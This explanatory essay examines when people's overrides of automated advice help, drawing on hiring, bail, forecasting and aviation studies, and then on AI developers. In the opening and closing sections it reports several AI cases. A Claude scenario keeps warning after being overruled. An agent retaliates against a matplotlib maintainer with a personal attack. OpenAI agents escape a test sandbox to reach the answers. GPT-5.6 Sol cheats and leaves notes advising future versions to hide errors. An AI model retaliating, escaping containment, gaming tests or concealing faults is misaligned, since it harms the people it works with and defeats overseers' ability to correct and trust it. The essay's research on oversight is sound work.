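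The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a research scenario in which Claude warned that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to stop, but it kept raising the alarm. The scenario provides evidence about how Claude behaves when someone overrules it, but not about which side was right, because there was no real model to check.

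In a real case outside AI development, a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). The incident shows that people who reject an agent's work can face retaliation, but it doesn't show whether the maintainer was right about the code.

OpenAI and Anthropic count how often people correct their agents, but these counts do not separate necessary corrections from mistaken ones. The lack of scored cases is unsurprising, because a researcher who rejects a model's suggestion usually moves on without testing it, and a company has little reason to publish details of its unfinished research. We therefore cannot infer from it how often researchers are right to reject a model's suggestion.

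Anthropic may already have some of the data it would need. Engineers overruled the automatic code reviewer when they merged a change unaltered despite its warning, and the company could check how many of these changes later caused the fault the reviewer had predicted. A fault would suggest that the override was wrong, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that it was right, because some bugs take a long time to appear.

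For small training experiments, a developer could learn more by trying some of the rejected suggestions. Suppose a team turns down 1,000 of a model's proposals, picks 50 of them at random and runs each alongside what the team chose instead. If the model's proposal does better in 10 cases, the team was wrong in about 20% of its rejections, with a plausible range of 10% to 34%. Picking at random matters because a team that retested only the rejections it already regretted would repeat the selection problem in Anthropic's 129 moments. Outside AI development, researchers have scored overrides in hiring, bail and sales forecasting, where the records are better.

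## Hiring, bail and sales forecasts, where overrides were scored

In hiring, bail and sales forecasting, people can often reject a formula's recommendation, and records show what happened afterwards. Three large studies used such records to find out how well people overrule the formula, and in all three, many overrides made the results worse. Whether that justifies removing the power to overrule depends on what the researchers could measure and how much the good overrides helped.

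The formulas in these studies were much simpler than a language model, so we cannot infer from the results how often an AI researcher would be right to reject a model's advice. The studies' methods are more useful, because an AI developer scoring overrides would face the same difficulties.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Workers often left soon after the firms had paid to train them, and half of those who had left had stayed 99 days or less. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred.

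The test contained useful information. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare similar workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 26% longer.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager passed over two greens to hire the yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring four yellows and no greens would have made 20, so the exception rate is 10%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

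Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who stayed for less time. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation above average (about 10 percentage points) went with about 6% less time in the job. This is the reverse of what we would expect if managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. The 26% gain shrank to about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average exception rate.

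This method can identify managers whose exceptions were bad on average, but not which exceptions were mistakes, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers could make part of that comparison using applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on. Yellows and greens passed over for reds stayed 12% and 14% longer than the reds. But managers eventually hired all of these applicants, and the ones they never hired may have been weaker.

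The records also showed hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow applicant would look like an override. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such false overrides were less likely.

Managers might also have been looking for something other than a long stay, such as fast work. The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers. That mostly answers the objection for this job, in which people work alone on one simple task. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be worth more in complex jobs, and that some managers in their study may have had valuable information.

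### Bail judges and the outcomes that never occurred

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm turned facts such as age and previous convictions into risk scores and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

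A judge who detains many defendants will see little misconduct, even if she chooses poorly whom to detain. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 of them are the same people, and nine of those 70 commit misconduct. Nobody knows what the other ten would have done, because the judge detained them. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 9 to 19, which may be better or worse than the judge's 13. In the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers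 filled the gaps with the most or least favourable assumptions.

A developer who cancels a model's release creates the same kind of gap, because nobody sees how the model would have behaved in use. A cautious override may therefore never be proved right or wrong.

The researchers used the court's rota to narrow the range. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their cases show how such people behave when free. Where no judge had released everyone in a group, the researchers plotted misconduct against the judges' release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

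By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Together, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 points. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random, though the standard error is 14 points. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge had gone and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

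Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The number of cases would still have risen, from 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. The 17 people detained out of every 100 would therefore have added about 1.5 cases, which means roughly 9% of them would have committed misconduct. If that is right, the judges detained people who were a smaller risk than those they released. But the margin of error is wide, and the true figure for the detained group could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

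A judge may also have aims that the algorithm does not measure. The researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and the results were similar. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the weaker judges were probably not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness. The method works here because the law gives bail judges a single aim. In sentencing, where a judge may weigh several aims, it would count some legitimate choices as errors.

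The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm rejected its advice about as often as their colleagues, so they did not succeed by deferring to it. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while their less skilled colleagues gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while free before trial.

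Judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But the estimates were too noisy to assess individual judges reliably, so a court could know that some of its judges overrule the algorithm well without being sure which ones.

### Sales forecasts that planners changed

A changed sales forecast is easier to score because the company later learns how much it sold and can compare that with both the original and the changed forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this for three manufacturers and a retailer. Software predicted each product's sales from past sales, and planners raised or lowered the forecast when they expected something the software had no data on, such as a promotion.

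Suppose the software predicts 600 sales, a planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The error grows from 3.4% of actual sales to 12.1%, so the change was a mistake. An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the errors before and after the planners' changes:

| Planners' change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
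|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it much more accurate, while raising it often made it less accurate. The researchers blame optimism, since planners tend to expect too much from a promotion. But the measure exaggerates the difference, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Counting changes in the wrong direction avoids this problem. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward ones went the wrong way, which is a smaller gap.

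Larger changes were also more likely to be in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that a large change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have solid information. Small changes were mostly a waste of time. Planners at the food company changed 91% of their forecasts, some apparently just to show they were doing their job.

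Overall, the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward changes would have increased the improvement to more than 20 points. That figure appears to be the average for the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the improvement is about 9 points, still two and a half times the actual gain.

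When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they were often setting it at the amount of stock that would rarely run out, for example 550 units instead of 500. These changes scored very badly as predictions of sales, though they may have been sensible decisions about stock. The researchers discovered what the planners were doing only after seeing the scores. The planners had not defined what they were predicting or checked whether the extra stock was worth its cost, so nobody can tell whether the changes were mistakes.

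Overrides may also look good only because the formula they correct is weak. The retailer's downward changes cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given 24.5%. The manufacturers' planners clearly knew something useful, because the error on the forecasts they lowered was 26.6%, while repeating the previous month's sales would have given 41.4%.

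Sales figures are also incomplete, because a shop that runs out of a product records only what it sold, not what customers wanted. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

### People and AI across hundreds of experiments

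Each of these studies tested one kind of decision, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

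The AI may still have helped people. If a person gets 70% of answers right, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the AI has helped the person, even though the pair did worse than the AI alone. The same team later found this pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers and found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

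The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The benchmark is also slightly too high. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher in an experiment, and the combination is compared with that higher score. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

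These experiments measured finished work rather than individual overrides, but they give reason to doubt that a person's approval always improves a strong model's decision. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those tasks may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a lead for further experiments. The finding also fits an old argument about when a person should overrule a formula.

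### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s. He generally favoured the formulas, but he described a case in which a person should ignore one. A formula might use a man's habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should bet against the formula, even if it normally forecasts much better than they do. The formula does not account for broken legs because they hardly ever occur in data about cinema visits.

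In AI development, the equivalent might be a researcher who knows that a faulty server produced last night's test scores, when the model that recommends a release is given only the scores.

The argument applies only when a fact is decisive, the person can verify it, and the formula lacks it. A feeling that the man looked tired yesterday, unlike a broken leg, does not meet these conditions. People who are allowed to overrule a formula whenever they think they have found an exception tend to do so too often.

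Suppose ten of 1,000 predictions involve a broken leg. A person recognises nine of them, but also wrongly sees a broken leg in 5% of the other 990 cases, or about 50. If the person overrides the prediction each time, only nine of the 59 overrides, or about 15%, are right. The overrides are still worth making if a correct one gains more than about 5.5 times what a mistaken one loses.

The bail study shows how hard it is to tell real exceptions from false ones. The judges' reports included facts the algorithm did not use, such as a defendant's address and the court staff's warnings about particular dangers. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which predicted little, and too little to the warnings, which predicted more. This information apparently led some judges to override the algorithm well and others to override it badly.

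### Most overrides can be wrong and still pay

The share of overrides that were mistakes is a poor measure of their value, because it ignores how much each one mattered. Take an invented record of 100 overrides. Seventy are wrong and cost 1 unit each, 29 are right and gain 1 unit each, and one is right and gains 100:

$$-70+29+100=+59.$$

A company that ended overrides because 70% of them were wrong would be 59 units worse off.

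The result depends entirely on one case. The other 99 overrides together lose 41 units, so the rare success has to gain more than 41 for the overrides to produce a net gain. A short record can easily contain no such success. If each override independently has a 1% chance of being the valuable kind, a batch of 100 contains none in 37% of cases, and the company sees only a loss. With 300 overrides, the chance of having none falls to 5%.

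This arithmetic does not prove that people should keep the power to overrule. A rare override can also be disastrous, such as when an engineer dismisses a correct warning, so overrides that are right 70% of the time could still produce a large net loss. The manufacturers' upward changes had a milder form of this problem, lowering the median error but raising the average because some of the changes were very wrong. Anyone who defends a poor record by appealing to rare successes needs some evidence that they occur and that rare disasters do not outweigh them.

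Angelova and colleagues did account for the size of mistakes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. But they used the lowest available cost in each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. This gives a cautious estimate of what society would save by following the algorithm, but it also gives very little credit to a judge who detains someone who would have killed, and an override like that could make up for many small mistakes.

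### When to remove the power to overrule

Removing people's power to override a system is easiest to justify when even the best overrides gain little. Small changes to sales forecasts are an example, since they rarely helped and took up planners' time. The pharmaceutical company in the study spent about 80 working hours a month on forecast review meetings. It could ban small changes and still allow the large ones, which were more likely to reflect real information.

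For overrides that matter more, a company needs a record that measures what it actually wants, weights gains and losses by size, and is long enough to include rare cases. It should then compare a complete ban on overrides with narrower limits. An employer could cap the number of exceptions each manager makes, so that managers save them for the applicants they feel surest about. A court could require judges to name a fact that the algorithm lacks. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to record a reason for every change, which none of the four companies they studied did effectively.

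Limits on overrides can also apply in only one direction. The manufacturers would have gained from a rule that let planners lower forecasts but not raise them, though Fildes and Goodwin consider a total ban on upward changes unrealistic in most companies. An AI developer could let a reviewer delay a release that a model recommends, but not approve one that has failed a safety test. This would suit a developer who thinks a needless delay does much less harm than a dangerous release.

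The bail results strongly support limiting most judges' overrides, at least for the aims the law allows. The case for ending overrides altogether is weaker, because some judges improved on the algorithm and their methods might be teachable.

Even a good record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. The city in the bail study temporarily stopped using its algorithm in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews. Someone needs the authority to switch a formula off when circumstances change, even if nobody may alter its individual recommendations. This is especially important where one correct override could save many lives, as in an aircraft cockpit.

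A complete ban on overrides also prevents a company from learning whether they would help. The company can avoid this by asking people to record what they would have done, without letting them act on it. It can easily score these unused judgements for sales forecasts and small training experiments. In bail decisions, some outcomes would still be missing, because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released.

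### A check in name only

A record of overrides shows only some of a reviewer's mistakes, because it leaves out the bad recommendations she approved. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them bad, and a reviewer rejects 100, including 30 of the bad ones. The record shows her 70 mistaken overrides but not the 20 bad recommendations she approved. If her employer criticises her for the 70, she can keep future records free of mistakes by approving everything. All 50 bad recommendations would then go through, even though she still has the right to reject them.

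Bail research suggests that blame can influence people in this way. Albright compared cases where judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases where they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions of risk had not, so the judges were not just responding to new information about the defendant. Albright thinks that a recommendation may make a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the algorithm if a release goes wrong. The lenient decisions may still have been good ones.

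Public pressure can similarly make people agree with an algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

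A low override rate can therefore mean either that the machine makes few errors or that its reviewers have stopped trying to catch them. An organisation can find out which by mixing some recommendations it knows to be wrong with the real ones. If reviewers reject 45 of 50 wrong recommendations, they are paying attention. If they reject only five, they would miss 90% of such errors, and the organisation should not count their approval as a safeguard.

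## Overruling automatic systems in the cockpit, at Überlingen and on the Boeing 737 MAX

Average results are a reasonable way to judge overrides of a hiring test or a sales forecast, but they are not much help in judging a single decision that could kill everyone on an aircraft. Accident investigators reconstruct such a decision second by second, and can often establish what information each person and system had. Near Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a crew rejected a correct automatic instruction and 71 people died. On a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, a crew switched off an automatic function that was endangering the aircraft, and landed safely.

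### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works without ground equipment. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. It uses the replies to calculate where they are heading, and updates the time to closest approach every second. If a collision threatens, a recorded voice first announces traffic and then gives an order. The TCAS computers in the two aircraft coordinate their orders so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

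BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, gives the following sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits. The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. The message lasts almost eight seconds. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb, just as its crew begin to descend. It orders the Boeing to descend, and the captain complies. |
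| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
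| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

### Why the matching instruction made the descent fatal

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller wanted the Tupolev to pass beneath the Boeing while the Boeing stayed level. By the time their paths crossed, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, which would have been enough.

TCAS had the opposite plan. It sent the Boeing down because the Boeing was already about 50 feet lower, so neither aircraft would have to cross the other's height. The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach the required rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the Tupolev had climbed in the same way, the vertical gap after 36 seconds would have been roughly

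$$2\left(\tfrac12\times12\times25+24\times25\right)=1{,}500\text{ feet}.$$

If the Tupolev had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the gap would have been about 750 feet. Descending was worse because it took the Tupolev towards the height to which TCAS was sending the Boeing. Under existing German guidance, a pilot who decided not to follow TCAS was never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, since the system might be coordinating with another aircraft.

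TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended almost together and did not meet the conditions for a reversal. The Boeing's crew followed the instruction to descend faster, which reduced the small height difference that remained.

### The controller's older copy of the same data

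The controller's radar displayed heights from the same transponders that TCAS used, but the picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. He therefore had an older copy of the data in the TCAS computers and was not an independent source for the aircraft's heights.

At 21:35:12 the controller's screen showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within the normal tolerance. A second later he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, although it had already descended to about 35,600. He also told them it was ahead to their right when it was to their left. The next picture, the first to show the descent clearly, appeared eight seconds before the collision. By then he had turned to another screen to help a delayed Airbus land.

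Nobody had yet activated the link that could have sent TCAS orders to the ground automatically. The controller could learn of the Boeing's descent only from his radar or its crew, and the crew could not report it immediately because he was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev.

He was also working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The BFU lists this thin staffing among the systemic causes. Technical work had also disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. If he had given his instruction about a minute earlier, the aircraft would have stayed properly separated and TCAS would not have intervened.

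Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger in time. Their alarm sounded at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The main telephone lines were out of service because of the technical work, and the backup was faulty. The rules required the Karlsruhe controllers to consult Zurich before intervening with aircraft under its control, so without a working line they could not act on the warning.

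The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night, with no horizon or other reference, they could not judge its height or path well enough to choose a manoeuvre. BFU concludes that a pilot in this position has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

### What the crew had learned, and the later rule

The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS order. But it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and listed the response to a "climb" order as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority over TCAS.

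International rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvres opposite to TCAS instructions in a technical annex, but its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". European guidance was to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but this was not legally binding on either airline.

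The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, while the Tupolev's pilots had taken a theoretical course and practised aboard a parked aircraft. The Tupolev's pilots also had little experience with the system because Russia did not require it on domestic flights. BFU suggests that the captain may not have fully understood that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft a complementary instruction, or may simply have trusted the controller more than TCAS.

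A pilot who knew that TCAS coordinates its orders between aircraft would have understood from "climb" that the other crew had probably just heard "descend". A pilot who thought TCAS advised only one aircraft would have taken the order as a second opinion that disagreed with the controller's.

The Tupolev's copilot apparently understood the danger better than the captain. He twice mentioned the TCAS order to climb, but he had no official role on this flight, and the captain was the airline's chief pilot. BFU finds the captain's choice understandable because the controller's urgent message had reached him first and seemed to decide the question. BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

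In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Crews no longer have to decide in a few seconds which instruction takes priority.

The exception for danger still lets pilots refuse a TCAS order when another system has information that TCAS lacks. The Tupolev's manual, for example, already gave priority to the ground proximity warning, because a pilot should not fly into a mountain to avoid another aircraft. A later version of TCAS is also better at detecting when one crew is not following its order and reversing the other crew's order.

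### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The automatic function in the 737 MAX accidents relied on much weaker data. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up when its angle of attack is high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

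Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like the previous model. MCAS could act when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If it detected a high angle of attack, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but the original MCAS used only one of them on each flight. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, found that a faulty sensor had been the only source of data for MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018. It also described MCAS as undisclosed. Pilots' manuals did not describe the system, and pilots did not know that a single bad reading could make it repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down.

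One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the reading remained high, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports findings on why this was so hard to counter. Boeing had reasoned that pulling back on the control column would be enough. But the column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, which become less able to hold the nose up as the stabiliser tilts further. In a simulator test after the crash, the column became "too heavy" to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot had not countered. To stop MCAS reliably, pilots had to use the cut-out switches, which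 disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

The crew of the flight that crashed and the crew of the flight the day before each took about eight seconds to respond, long enough for MCAS to complete most of one activation.

The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and distorted the airspeed and height on his display. A captain could easily take the stall warning as a sign that the nose did need to come down, although the warning and MCAS both relied on the same bad reading. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but it did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

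### The Lion Air flight that landed safely

On 28 October 2018, the aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the newly installed faulty sensor. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and with the standby instruments, which were separate from both. He found that only his own disagreed, so he handed control to the first officer.

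He then noticed that the aircraft trimmed its nose down whenever the first officer stopped trimming it up. He used the cut-out switches to disconnect the motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. For the rest of the flight the crew moved the stabiliser with a hand-operated wheel.

The crew overrode MCAS without knowing it existed. They only had to recognise that something was moving the stabiliser wrongly and know which switches would stop it. Reconnecting the motor also showed that its movements were causing the trouble.

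A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them, so their success does not prove that any competent crew would have managed it. Their decision to continue to Jakarta with the stall warning still active was more questionable than their decision to cut off the motor.

The next crew did not receive the information that had saved the flight. The captain's report to the mechanics mentioned faulty speed and height readings but not the stick shaker or the use of the cut-out switches. KNKT found that the fault remained after this incomplete entry.

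### Two crashes and a redesign

The next morning, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim switches and kept the aircraft under control for several minutes. Each override worked only briefly because MCAS kept starting again. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose dropped further and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

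Investigators concluded that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the automatic system (Euronews, 2019). The design was one of several causes. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the final report listed nine contributing factors and found that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident.

Before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the American regulator had told pilots to use the checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself. After a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the crew used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. But the stabiliser had already tilted the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew reconnected the motor, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing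 all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling of speed contributed to the crash. Regardless, cutting off the motor was the right response to the false signal, but the crew did it too late to regain control by hand.

After the Lion Air report, Boeing described a redesign in which MCAS activates only if both sensors agree. It can activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training. If the sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, and MCAS can safely stay off without identifying which, because it is needed only in unusual conditions. If both sensors failed in the same way, the comparison would not detect the fault, so the limits on what MCAS can do still matter.

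### Independent information and the time to use it

A rule that pilots should always obey automatic systems would have saved the Tupolev, but it would have prevented the first Lion Air crew from overriding a system that was acting on faulty sensor data. A rule that favoured human judgement would have had the opposite effect. The crucial difference between the two cases was whether the humans or the automatic system had accurate information that the other lacked.

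At Überlingen, the controller had no better information about the aircraft's heights than TCAS did, and he knew nothing about the plan for both aircraft behind the TCAS order. On the first Lion Air flight, the first officer's display and the standby instruments gave the captain evidence that did not depend on the faulty sensor. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, this was decisive information that the machine lacked.

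In either cockpit, counting how many warnings or people agreed would have been a poor way to decide what to do, because some of them relied on the same source. Pilots needed to know where each piece of information came from, which is hard to work out in an emergency without earlier training.

The time available also made some checks practical and others useless. The Tupolev's captain had 36 seconds between the order to climb and the collision, and questioning the controller could have used up the time he needed to climb. The Lion Air captain could compare instruments and test the motor because his first officer was countering each movement of the stabiliser.

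The consequences of a mistaken override also differed. If the Lion Air captain had wrongly cut off the stabiliser motor, the aircraft would have been harder to fly, but he could have reconnected the motor. The Tupolev's captain needed stronger evidence before descending against TCAS, because a mistake would take him towards the other aircraft, possibly with no time to correct it.

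## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can see only what an AI company shows them, and they have mostly tested models for a short time just before release. In autumn 2026 two developers gave them more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working in its offices with access close to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for narrower investigations.

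### Why testing only the finished model comes too late

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that some evaluators argue a review at the end of development misses behaviour that appears during training or while the company is using the model internally. Apollo's project at OpenAI covers both of these earlier stages.

One reason to evaluate models earlier is that they can do damage before their release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to that test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the versions involved. It adds that a model inside a company could quietly sabotage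 the code researchers use for experiments.

Training can also teach a model to hide a fault from the tests instead of fixing it, and a test of the finished model gives the same result either way. An evaluator who can see the reward records and test checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, has a better chance of telling which happened.

The worry is plausible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

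METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. The model cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed the problems and shared them. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that tests before release cannot settle this question because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

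### What METR's earlier reviews could establish

METR carried out the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

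The evaluation also showed how much a scoring rule can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as success gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust and published all three. A developer that published only one could have made the horizon look up to about 24 times longer or shorter.

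In an earlier review, in May, METR concluded that the section on the dangers of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected that the staff survey was weak and that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If AI helped people finish a year's work in six months while they still made every important decision, a test that looks only for full automation would not detect this speedup, even though it would halve the time to prepare for new risks.

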